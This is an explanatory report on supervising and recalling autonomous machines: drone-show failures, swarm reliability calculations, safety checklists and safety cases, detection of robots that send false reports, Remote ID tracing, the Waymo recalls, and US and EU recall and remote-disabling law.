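The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, let this one continue. Pausing it took several steps, and the pilot judged that stopping the remaining drones or bringing them back could be more dangerous than letting them finish. They completed the show and landed normally. The decision may have been right, but it shows how little one supervisor can do about a fleet-wide fault once the drones are in the air. The best chance to prevent the accident was before launch, and the pilot later told investigators that another five or ten minutes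 with the checklist might have prevented it.

Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Independent verification addresses what went wrong most directly. A second pilot helps if they check the settings separately, but not if both pilots rely on the same display, which in this case showed the drones as ready although their flight paths were missing. Software could make the check more reliable by comparing the path stored on each drone with the approved plan and blocking the launch if they differ.

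A fault in one drone is easier to contain than one that brings down dozens. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reported that during a British show with 540 drones, vibration, possibly from a worn motor, caused an error in one drone's altitude estimate. The estimate wrongly showed the drone descending, so it climbed to compensate. At 196 metres, outside its geofence, its motors cut out automatically. Only that drone fell, but it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the safety area.

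*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the final report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a 500-drone show in Melbourne in July 2023. After launch, the pilot could see that many drones were out of position, and the control computer displayed multiple errors. The fleet still began moving to the show area automatically, and drones ditched in the harbour.

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited for a person by default and blocked the road, while the Melbourne drones went ahead without one. An operator has to choose the default for each situation. Drones at a cleared launch site should stay there until the pilot approves the next stage, because waiting uses little more than battery charge. A car in the middle of a junction should clear the junction before requesting help. The hardest case is hovering drones that have already drifted into one another's paths,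 because both stopping and continuing may cause collisions.

### Why swarms are harder to supervise

Designers of a swarm want a particular behaviour from the group but can program only the individual robots. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, call this the micro–macro link problem. Before deployment, designers can run the rules in simulation or on real robots to see how the group behaves. Checking a change to the rules is much harder once the swarm is at work, because no simulation covers everything the robots may meet.

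An open environment makes the problem worse. Researchers have often found rules for one behaviour in a closed laboratory, but Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, call designing a large swarm that works straight away in the real world "a mess", a term from systems theory for a set of problems that nobody can solve separately. For example, whether a swarm should learn from experience affects how its designers can verify it, which in turn affects what a regulator will allow.

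Strobel and his co-authors suggest that language models could help. A supervisor could ask a swarm about its state and give it general commands in ordinary language, and a model on board could write new control code when the robots meet something unexpected. If this halved the time for an intervention from one minute to 30 seconds, the fan-out in the first example would rise from 31 to 61. However, the robots would run code written during a mission before anyone could inspect it, and that code may contain security weaknesses. As a compromise, they propose letting the model adjust a few settings in programs that people have already checked, which seems the better choice near bystanders. The article is a proposal and does not measure how many robots one person could supervise this way.

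### When one robot holds back the rest

*From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) describes experiments by Winfield and Jan Dyre Bjerknes that show when a swarm does not become more reliable as it grows. Engineers often assume that larger swarms are more reliable because the other robots can carry on if one fails.

In one experiment, ten small wheeled robots had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot moved away from neighbours that were too close and turned back when it had lost touch with too many of them. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked by others. This difference moved the front of the group towards the beacon, and the rest followed to stay connected. The behaviour depended on the group, since no robot was programmed to drive to the beacon.

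Bjerknes and Winfield then examined different failures. A robot that lost all power became an obstacle, and the others went round it. One with failed infrared sensors wandered out of the group and became a moving obstacle. The worst failure was in a robot whose motors had stopped working while its electronics still worked. The others still treated it as a member and stayed close to it, so it anchored the whole group. A healthy robot could also get trapped beside it.

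The group usually pulled free eventually. With ten robots and one of these partial failures, that took 870 seconds (14.5 minutes) on average, which Winfield calls the self-repair time. A larger group takes longer because it is wider and moves more slowly. In his model, the time is proportional to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot.

During that time other robots may fail too. Winfield uses a standard reliability formula to calculate the chance that enough of them keep working. If each of *N* robots is still working with probability *p*, and the group needs at least *k* of them, the chance of success is

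*R = the sum, for i from k to N, of C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)*

where *C(N, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. For failures that occur at a constant rate, *p = e^(−t/M)*, where *t* is the time and *M* the mean time between failures. Winfield cautiously assumed that the group could tolerate motor failures in no more than 10 per cent of its robots at once and that each robot failed on average once in eight hours. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

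| Robots | Self-repair time | Failures the group can tolerate | Chance of staying within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 89% |
| 50 | 73 minutes | 5 | 27% |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 10 | under 0.1% |

The same formula can give the opposite result if failed robots drop out and half the group is enough to finish the job. Each robot has a 61 per cent chance of still working after four hours, so a group of ten has an 84 per cent chance of having at least five working robots, while a group of 100 has about a 99 per cent chance of having at least 50. Extra robots help in this case because a failed robot does not hinder the others.

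Brooks and Flynn's argument for exploring planets with many cheap robots relied on this second situation. The argument applies much better to robots that take separate soil samples than to robots that have to move together.

The table overstates the danger in some ways. It assumes every failure is the worst kind, although many robots would lose power altogether or fail in less harmful ways. It also extends a measurement on ten robots to 100, and the figures apply only to this method of moving as a group. Delivery drones that fly separate routes would not anchor one another, though a drone stuck on a shared landing pad could hold up the rest. The table may also understate the danger, because the formula leaves out common-mode failures.

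Winfield concluded that swarms tolerate many faults but that large ones need something like an immune system to deal with partial failures. For instance, a robot could stop counting a neighbour as a member of the swarm if that neighbour reports that it is moving but stays in the same place. The human supervisor would then not have to find the faulty robot among many others. However, the robots might also exclude a healthy neighbour that has stopped for a good reason.

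### A checklist for a harbour swarm

In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) propose ten questions that engineers should answer before they release a swarm. They apply the questions to an imaginary swarm of 100 "bubblebots", small floating robots that spread through an enclosed harbour, measure pollution and show their readings with coloured lights. The table summarizes the questions and answers.

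| Question | Answer for the harbour robots |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the use ethical? | Monitoring pollution benefits the public. The designers would consult ethical standards and harbour users. |
| 2. Is it legal? | The robots must meet environmental, maritime and safety rules and may need liability insurance. |
| 3. Can anyone analyse a failure? | The robots or outside cameras keep short recordings, like an aircraft's flight recorder. |
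| 4. Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? | An operator on the harbourside broadcasts a stop message, and the robots gather in one area for collection. |
| 5. Can one robot physically harm anyone or anything? | It is too small to damage boats and too large for birds or fish to eat. It floats, and it switches off if it fails. |
| 6. Can the group cause physical harm? | The designers study its effects on wildlife and program the robots not to form dense clusters. |
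| 7. Can one robot's behaviour be unsafe? | Tests reduce erratic lights that could alarm people, and neighbours can point out a faulty robot. |
| 8. Can a failure of the group's behaviour be unsafe? | The swarm starts with less dangerous pollutants whose presence people can easily check. |
| 9. Can someone hack one robot? | A simple design offers fewer ways in and stores little private information. |
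| 10. Can someone subvert the group? | Robots identify fellow members by a signature and signal low confidence when readings look unusual. |

Questions 5 to 10 come in pairs because a group can be dangerous even when each robot in it is harmless. One bubblebot drifting against a hull does no damage, but 100 of them packed round a mooring might. The answer to question 5 also addresses the motor failure that held Winfield's group in place. If a bubblebot switches off when its motors fail, it becomes an ordinary obstacle instead of a false member of the group, provided it notices the fault.

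Comparing the answers can reveal conflicts between safeguards before the robots reach a harbour, where finding such problems is more expensive. After a stop message, all the robots head for the same place, which causes the crowding that the answer to question 6 is meant to prevent. Designers would have to choose a collection area without boats or let the robots come in gradually. The stop message also passes from robot to robot, so a few dead radios could leave part of the swarm out of reach.

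The checklist can show only that the designers have considered a danger and planned a response. It sets no limits on the number of dense clusters or the time collection may take, and no standard for evidence, so two teams could answer every question with very different levels of safety. Hunt and Hauert call it preliminary and do not claim that their harbour assessment is exhaustive. The checklist would work best as the first page of an application to a regulator, with test results supporting each answer.

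### From a checklist to a safety case

AERoS (Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms) calls for that evidence. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) adapted it from guidance for machine-learning systems because existing robot standards concentrate on individual robots. Their example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns coats at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

The process has six stages:

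1. Define the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards, such as robots blocking an important route.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements.
3. Decide which data, test environments and measures will show whether the swarm meets them.
4. Design rules for the individual robots that should produce the desired group behaviour.
5. Verify that behaviour by mathematical analysis, simulation or physical tests.
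6. Put the rules on the real robots and test them again in realistic conditions, with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the system fails at any stage, the developers return to an earlier one.

In the cloakroom example, the process sets numerical requirements, which makes it much more specific than a checklist. A robot must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest, and the limit is 0.5 metres per second within two metres of trained staff. Each trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots, and no more than five robots may request help from staff at the same time. The requirements also cover operation with faults, such as when 10 per cent of the robots lose communication or half have motor trouble.

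The limit of five requests prevents a surge like the one in San Francisco from reaching the supervisor, but more than five robots may still need help at once, so the sixth needs a safe place to wait. The limit may also conflict with the requirement that every robot outside the delivery area move at least once every 100 seconds. If one person answers the requests and each intervention takes a minute, the third robot in the queue waits two minutes, and it breaks the rule if it cannot move without help. Verification should expose conflicts like this because it tests the requirements together.

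Abeywickrama and Wilson had an expert in safety-critical systems review the cloakroom requirements, and they checked all but one of the requirements in a simulation of a four-by-four-metre laboratory. This suggests that the requirements are coherent and that a swarm could meet them in a small space. It does not show that robots can serve 10,000 guests, who may be drunk, carry children or leave all at once when the concert ends. The process requires developers to record the differences they expect between testing and use, so the record will omit any they do not foresee.

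A regulator also cannot learn from AERoS whether the numbers are right. A limit of 20 robots per person may be safe in a quiet cloakroom but far too high in a crowded one. The paper has no worked example of the complete process. Abeywickrama and Wilson leave that to future work, along with trials on other kinds of swarm. AERoS does provide a record that others can challenge, so an inspector who doubts the limit of 20 can ask which test supports it.

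### False reports and open membership

The methods described so far mostly deal with robots that fail by accident or that one organisation owns. A swarm may also contain robots that send false information, either because a sensor is broken or because someone wants to mislead the group. Researchers call both Byzantine robots.

A few robots that send false reports can do considerable damage when the group averages its reports. Suppose 12 robots estimate how much of a floor is white, and the true answer is 25 per cent. If eight report 25 per cent and four report zero, the average is 16.7 per cent. The median, the middle value when the reports are put in order, would still be 25 per cent. But the median fails once false reports form a majority, and robots that accurately report what they measured seldom agree so closely. One that has spent its time in a white corner will report a high value,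 which may be mistaken for a false report.

A dishonest robot that knows a fixed rule for rejecting unusual reports can also keep its false reports just within the limit and gradually shift the group's answer. If the rule compares each report with the group's current estimate, false reports can eventually move that estimate so far that the group rejects honest ones.

The danger is greater in an open swarm, which robots can join or leave during operation. Such swarms could be useful when several companies' robots share a place, but nobody knows in advance how many members are reliable. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests a way for the robots to vote on which members stay. The robots keep a shared record on a blockchain, a ledger that is very hard to alter, and a program on it counts their votes.

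In the simulations, each robot checked the others' recent estimates about every eight minutes and could propose a vote. If enough robots proposed one, each eligible member submitted a list of suspects. The program removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists and received at least five votes. The original members could vote from the start, but newcomers first had to complete a probation by contributing either one or ten valid estimates.

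The researchers simulated small wheeled robots estimating the share of white tiles on a floor and ran each condition ten times. Every run lasted an hour and began with 12 robots. Some false robots always reported zero, while others used the subtler approach of staying close to the group's average. False robots also voted against honest ones. There were three experiments:

- **False robots already present:** four of the original 12 were false, and each removal brought in three newcomers, each with a 50 per cent chance of being false.
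- **Attempted takeover:** all 12 original robots were honest, but every newcomer was false. New ones arrived at set times, and two more came after each removal.
- **Growth with mixed newcomers:** the group again began with honest robots, and each newcomer had a 50 per cent chance of being false.

The longer probation generally worked better. Groups that used it removed a similar or larger share of the false robots and fewer honest ones. The difference was greatest in the attempted takeover. With the short probation, false newcomers soon gained votes and removed honest members, and at the peak they made up the entire group. With the long probation, they still reached 80 per cent of the group, but their share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when the researchers added no more of them. The original members could recover even as a minority because most of the false robots did not yet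 have a vote.

The short probation also showed that the group depended on its original robots. Only they could add entries to the shared record, so when too many of them were removed, the record could stall and the group could no longer vote any robot out.

The detection method treated nearly identical reports from three or more robots as a sign of collusion. That makes sense while honest estimates vary, but honest robots also begin to agree as they approach the right answer. In the growth experiment, the groups removed many honest robots for this and other reasons, especially when the false robots were subtle. A company whose working robot was expelled from a shared delivery area would want a way to appeal.

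Zakir and colleagues also did four runs with real robots, one for each combination of probation and false behaviour. These runs covered only the attempted takeover. Each started with eight robots on a floor of one square metre, with at most 24 active at once. The number of robots changed in roughly the same way as in matching simulations. The method can therefore run on physical robots, but one run per combination is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

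Two assumptions limit how far the study's results apply to an open environment. The researchers controlled how quickly newcomers arrived, whereas a real attacker might try to add many false identities at once. They also did not test robots that behave well through probation and turn dishonest later. The researchers suggest that the swarm could handle these by weighing each robot's full history, but the version they tested used only recent estimates.

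The paper's most useful idea for supervision is its proposed division of work between people and robots. People would set the voting rules, the conditions for an emergency pause and the decisions that need human approval. The robots would handle routine removals within those limits. Rule changes would take effect only after a compulsory delay, so that a human supervisor had time to reject them. This arrangement would reduce the number of requests per robot, though someone would still have to be available during the delay. The robots' owners would also have to agree beforehand on who may pause the swarm, because no single operator answers for every robot in a shared swarm.

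After the group votes to exclude a robot from its decisions, someone still has to remove the machine. In the experiments with real robots, the researchers allowed two minutes after a removal to finish taking robots out before adding replacements. In a harbour or a busy street, an excluded robot would be in the way until someone collected it.

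## Tracing, recalling and disabling released machines

When a machine turns out to be defective after its release, someone has to find it before anyone can repair it or take it away. A recall is an organised attempt to do this for every machine with the same defect. The maker may collect the machines, or correct them where they are with a software update. Either kind of recall has six steps:

1. Someone notices the defect.
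2. The maker works out which machines have it.
3. The maker finds those machines and their owners.
4. The maker, the owners or a regulator limit the machines' use in the meantime.
5. The maker or the owners apply the remedy.
6. Someone checks how many machines have received the remedy and whether it works.

Companies that run their own fleets collect data from every trip, so they can spot a repeated error within days. A hobbyist whose drone loses power over an empty field may blame the battery and tell nobody. Even a commercial pilot flying under Part 107 must report an accident to the FAA only if it seriously injures someone, knocks them unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A fault could therefore bring down dozens of drones over empty land before anyone connected the cases.

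### Registration and Remote ID

A drone maker usually knows which serial numbers came from a faulty batch, but often not who bought them. The FAA's register could help identify some of the owners. It lists each commercial drone individually, and recreational flyers have to list the serial number of each drone that has Remote ID. But a hobbyist does not have to register a drone that weighs 250 grams or less. The register is also not set up for manufacturers to contact owners. US car makers have to notify the owners named in state registration records when they recall a car, but the drone rules impose no equivalent duty.

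Remote ID links a drone in the air to its entry in the register. A drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast either its serial number or a temporary code called a session ID, along with its own position and that of its control station, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Minimum message elements broadcast by standard remote identification unmanned aircraft*. *Operation of standard remote identification unmanned aircraft*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the broadcast to run from take-off to shutdown and the pilot to land as soon as practicable if it fails. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts its own serial number and gives the take-off point in place of the control station's position, according to eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*.

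Anyone in range can read the signal with a suitable phone, but it contains no name. Police need the FAA's records to link a serial number to a person. GAO found that by January 2026 the agency had built an interface, DiSCVR, that lets authorised users retrieve registration details.

A drone's Remote ID signal reaches only nearby receivers. The FAA had proposed that drones also report their positions over the internet, but its final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped that requirement. As a result, Remote ID gives the agency no live national map of drones. An FAA-funded study relied on 166 sensors at 64 locations, according to DroneXL (2026). If each sensor could detect drones within 5 kilometres and their ranges did not overlap, they would cover about 13,000 square kilometres, little more than a thousandth of the country.

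Unmanned Airspace reports that DJI made more than 96 per cent of the drones the researchers detected, and that one model, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, accounted for 19 per cent. The Mini 4 Pro weighs just under 250 grams with its standard battery, so many hobbyists can fly it without registering. The most common drone in the study may therefore be among the hardest to trace through the register, though DJI may know the owner from the account used to activate it.

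These sensors hear only drones that broadcast, so they cannot show how many do not. Other evidence suggests that compliance is patchy:

- Rupprecht Law, a law firm that works on drone regulation, counted 4,612 registered aircraft from DJI, Talos, EA Vision and XAG that appeared not to comply, or 62 per cent of the total. That total is only about 7,460, far too few to include DJI's camera drones, so the count probably covers mainly crop-spraying models. The firm also found that hardly any owners of drones without built-in Remote ID had added a module.
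- SkySafe, which sells drone detection, found in 2024 that 43 per cent of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID sent identifiers in a format that did not meet the FAA's standard. Parrot had based its system on an older French one.

Neither figure is a national compliance rate. Researchers could estimate one by placing radar or cameras beside the Remote ID sensors. If radar found 200 drones that were required to broadcast and the sensors detected broadcasts from 150 of them, compliance at that site would be 75 per cent, assuming the sensors missed no broadcasts. The research team behind the sensor network has asked the FAA for more sensors and for incentives or enforcement to improve adoption, according to DRONELIFE. Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* reports that pilots who break the rule already risk fines or the loss of their certificate.

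In the European Union, ordinary drone operators register themselves rather than each aircraft. Their drones broadcast the operator's registration number and the aircraft's serial number, so police can trace a flying drone to its operator. However, the register does not list operators by the drone model they own, so authorities cannot use it to contact everyone who owns a faulty model.

### Three recalls of Waymo cars

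Waymo owns every car that carries its driving software, so it does not have to trace anyone. Its recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 are unusually easy to follow because it had to describe each one to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The table summarises NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

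| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Trigger | From 22 September 2025, cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the stop signals still showed | On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in | Six cars entered closed work zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven did so near San Francisco on 18 May |
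| Interim limits | None listed | Same day: weather-related limits on service and changes to the cars' maps | Limits on freeway driving in April, and again on 19 May |
| Decision to recall | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Remedy | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 | Still in development when Waymo filed the report | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |

The school-bus fault came from an earlier update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and in mid-September it installed the new version on most of the fleet. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove off because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, and on October 30 the company decided to send out a correction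 before the next scheduled release. Police had issued 12 citations by then or soon after, but no collisions occurred.

NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the number of affected cars at 2,000, which was about a third too low. Waymo could give an exact number because it knew which software every car was running.

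Owning the cars also let Waymo complete the other steps quickly. It restricted its whole fleet on the day of the April flood, and it updated all 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall within 12 days. It finished that update two weeks before it formally decided on a recall. According to all three reports, Waymo did not need to notify owners or dealers.

The 12 days were partly deliberate, because Waymo sent the update to a few cars at a time. If the number of updated cars rose steadily, the average car waited about six days. A single overnight update would have removed the known fault sooner, but any unknown fault in the new version would have reached every car by morning. A staged update gives engineers time to notice a new fault and stop the rollout. Staging makes less sense if the existing fault is likely to kill someone while cars wait for the update, and in that case the company can take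 the cars off the road until they are updated.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request was reasonable, since Waymo could have imposed the restriction remotely, and a few hours each school day would have cost far less than a full suspension.

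### Why an update does not prove a repair

Waymo's December report gives a completion rate of 100 per cent, meaning that every car received the new software. The rate does not measure how often cars still passed school buses.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus, and that the school district reported another Waymo incident two days later. The immediate cause of at least the first incident was a human mistake that the November update could not have corrected.

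In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the remedy had worked. The agency noted that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

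A simple calculation helps to judge that reply. The 12 citations before the fix fell within 51 days, or one every 4.25 days. If such events occur independently at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is

*P = e^(−λt)*

If citations still came at an average of one every 4.25 days, two weeks without one would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, so such a gap would be fair evidence that the update had done something. Showing that it had removed at least nine tenths of the problem would take about 128 days without a citation, because at a tenth of the old rate, the chance of seeing none falls to 5 per cent only after that long.

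The period from the end of March to early November is more than 220 days, or about 140 excluding a long summer holiday. Waymo's reply is therefore good evidence that its cars now commit far fewer violations, provided police and bus cameras were catching them as reliably as before. But the reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, some four months after every car had the recall update, which would mean that later changes produced the improvement.

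The remedy in the work-zone recall more clearly fell short. After the April incidents in Phoenix, Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Seven cars then drove between the cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. The company restricted freeway driving again, wrote new software and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

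California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, for which it had no finished remedy. It also filed a recall for intersections where a person directs traffic, and had completed the update for that problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

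The November entries came 129 days after the last car received the June update. Four months without an entry would have looked convincing under the school-bus calculation, but that calculation assumes independent events. All seven cars in May made their mistake on a single day, and five of the six in April also made theirs on a single day. When cars running the same software meet the same unusual arrangement of cones, seven errors are closer to one failure than to seven. It is therefore more useful to count the different road closures that the cars have handled correctly, and a summer without entries may have included few difficult closures.

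Interim limits can also fail. A month after Waymo restricted driving in flood conditions, one of its empty cars got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The company then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already paused service in San Antonio, where the April incident had left a car in a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), had noted that Waymo lacked a final remedy and required the company to amend its report once it had one.

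Regulators could improve the sixth step by asking the company to report how many school buses, floods or work zones its cars encountered after the update and how many they handled wrongly, whatever the cause. The company could also return a tenth of the fleet to the restricted roads first. If three thousand cars return together and the remedy is inadequate, several may mishandle the first difficult road closure.

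### Machines with many owners

A company that recalls machines it has sold has to persuade their owners to cooperate. In November 2016, the camera maker GoPro recalled about 2,500 Karma drones because a few had lost power in flight, and asked owners to return them for a refund. GoPro had begun selling the Karma only 16 days earlier, so there were few drones to find and most buyers still had a receipt. A maker that discovers a similar fault after three years will have many more customers to reach, some of whom will have moved house, sold the drone or forgotten about it.

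In August 2017, after some of its small Spark drones lost power and fell, DJI released a software update for the aircraft and its battery. It announced that any Spark not updated by 1 September would be unable to take off.

The effect of such a measure is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 defective drones, reaches 60 per cent of the owners, and 70 per cent of those comply. It repairs 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4,200 drones, and 5,800 remain unrepaired. In general,

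*unrepaired machines = machines sold × (1 − share reached × share of those that comply)*

| Owners reached | Of those, owners who comply | Repaired | Unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 4,200 | 5,800 |
| 60% | 100% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 70% | 6,300 | 3,700 |
| 90% | 90% | 8,100 | 1,900 |

Even if every owner reached complied, 4,000 defective drones would remain. Finding more owners would leave slightly fewer, which is a reason to invest in registration before anything goes wrong. For Waymo both shares are 100 per cent, so every car gets the update.

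Now suppose the maker of the 5,800 unrepaired drones adds a compulsory update like DJI's, and 80 per cent of the drones connect to the internet before their next flight. The update repairs or grounds 4,640 of them, leaving 1,160 that can still fly with the defect. Some of those will never be flown again, so the number in use is lower. The maker can estimate the number in use from account activity, and a regulator should ask for that estimate along with the ordinary completion rate.

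A compulsory update cannot repair a loose latch or a badly made battery, though it can ground the drone until the owner sends it in. Updates also depend on the maker staying in business and continuing to support the product. In January 2020, owners around the world found that their GoPro Karma drones would not fly, apparently because of a date rollover in satellite-navigation data. GoPro had left the drone business two years earlier but still had to produce a fix. If the company had closed, the owners might have been left with drones that nobody could repair.

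### Who can order a recall

Makers begin most recalls themselves, often under pressure from a regulator. If a maker refuses, the power to order a recall depends on how the law classifies the machine.

| Machine | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless road vehicle | NHTSA can order a recall | National authorities and the European Commission can order one under Regulation 2018/858 |
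| Pavement delivery robot | No federal agency clearly can | National authorities can, under machinery law |
| Small drone | The FAA can restrict flights and reject designs, but has no recall power like NHTSA's | National authorities can, under Delegated Regulation 2019/945 |
| Household robot | The Consumer Product Safety Commission can, after a hearing | National authorities can, under product-safety and machinery law |

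The gaps in US law come from definitions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with dangerous household goods, but its governing law excludes aircraft, and US law treats a drone as an aircraft. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes a repair compulsory before further flight, but only for designs it has certified, and most small drones are not certified. It can instead withdraw its acceptance of a maker's declaration that a model meets the rules for Remote ID or for flights over people. That makes some uses of the drone unlawful but does not oblige the maker to repair it or pay for it.

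A pavement robot is probably not a motor vehicle under NHTSA's definition, because its maker did not build it mainly for roads. It is not clearly a consumer product either, since the delivery company keeps it. A city or state can withdraw the company's permit, which has much the same effect as a recall while one company owns the whole fleet. If companies begin selling such robots to thousands of shops, withdrawing permits will become a clumsy substitute.

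Regulators can also act faster on road vehicles through permits than through recall law. California's DMV acted six days after the work-zone incident of 5 November, without having to prove a defect in the software. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school-bus remedy almost a year after Waymo installed it. However, the DMV's order applies only in California, while a recall covers the whole country.

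European law has fewer gaps but more overlapping rules. Since 13 December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer product risks that more specific EU laws do not cover. Its recall rules also protect buyers of products covered by many of those laws, including consumer drones. A company must directly contact every affected customer it can identify and must normally offer a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice may not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". These rules address both shares in the recall formula.

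The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. It covers pavement robots and other autonomous mobile machines. It leaves out approved road vehicles, and it excludes aircraft equipment to the extent that EU aviation law already deals with the same hazards.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in connected products. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including providing security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The act excludes road vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules and products certified under its aviation law, but it covers most ready-made consumer drones, which have no such certificate. Most of the new duties do not apply to machines already on the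 market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, though the reporting duty does. Cheap drones sold in 2026 may therefore go without security updates while newer units of the same model receive them.

### Disabling machines remotely

The same connection that delivers an update can switch a machine off. Waymo can switch off its cars because it owns them, and a regulator can make it do so by restricting its permit. It is less clear when a maker may disable a machine that someone else has bought. DJI set its own deadline for Spark owners to update their drones or lose the ability to take off. The United States has no general rule on who may order the disabling of a privately owned machine, how much danger would justify it or how the owner could appeal.

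When people are in immediate danger, a maker should be able to disable machines before a regulator reviews the decision, as long as the review follows within a day or two. For a less urgent fault, owners need notice before a shutdown. A farmer whose spraying drone won't start in the one week when the crop needs treatment may lose far more than the price of the drone.

A machine's location when it is disabled matters as much as the legal authority to disable it. Stopping a drone's motors in the air brings it down, and a stopped car can block a street, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. A pavement robot that stops beside a wall is harmless, but one that stops in front of a dropped kerb may force a wheelchair user into the road. A safe disabling command therefore lets the machine finish its current trip but prevents the next one, as DJI did by blocking take-off. If a fault makes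 it dangerous to continue, the command should send the machine to the nearest safe stopping place.

A channel that can disable every machine also gives an attacker a way to do so. A stolen password, a dishonest employee or a typing mistake could ground a whole fleet, and the harm could be greater if the channel also accepts new flight instructions. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up process of several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, so an attacker who could break into one model could break into many.

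Limiting how many robots a command can reach per hour reduces the damage from a false command. Suppose a company runs 3,000 robots and limits a disabling command to 150 an hour. If staff notice a false command after two hours, it has stopped 300 robots instead of all 3,000. But a genuine emergency stop would take 20 hours at that rate. The company could keep the limit for ordinary use and let two senior employees lift it together, each with a separate key. It could also program every robot to reject certain commands, whoever sends them. A drone that always rejects orders to cut its motors over people is safer from attackers and operator mistakes, though a forced-landing system may need a carefully defined exception.

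### When the owner does not cooperate

Some owners ignore every notice, and a few deliberately keep a machine out of its maker's reach. They can leave a drone offline, install altered software or buy a drone that never connected to its maker. The authorities then have to deal with the machine in person.

Seizure on the ground is the simplest method. Remote ID can lead police to the pilot if the drone broadcasts accurate data, and courts can order the forfeiture of equipment used in a crime. In Britain, the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police order a pilot to land a drone when they have reasonable grounds to suspect certain offences. It also gives them powers to search and seize. Seizure is less practical for a recall, because an owner who missed the recall letter has usually committed no offence. If it took an officer three hours to trace and visit each owner,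 the 5,800 unrepaired drones in the example would take 17,400 hours, about a year's work for ten full-time officers.

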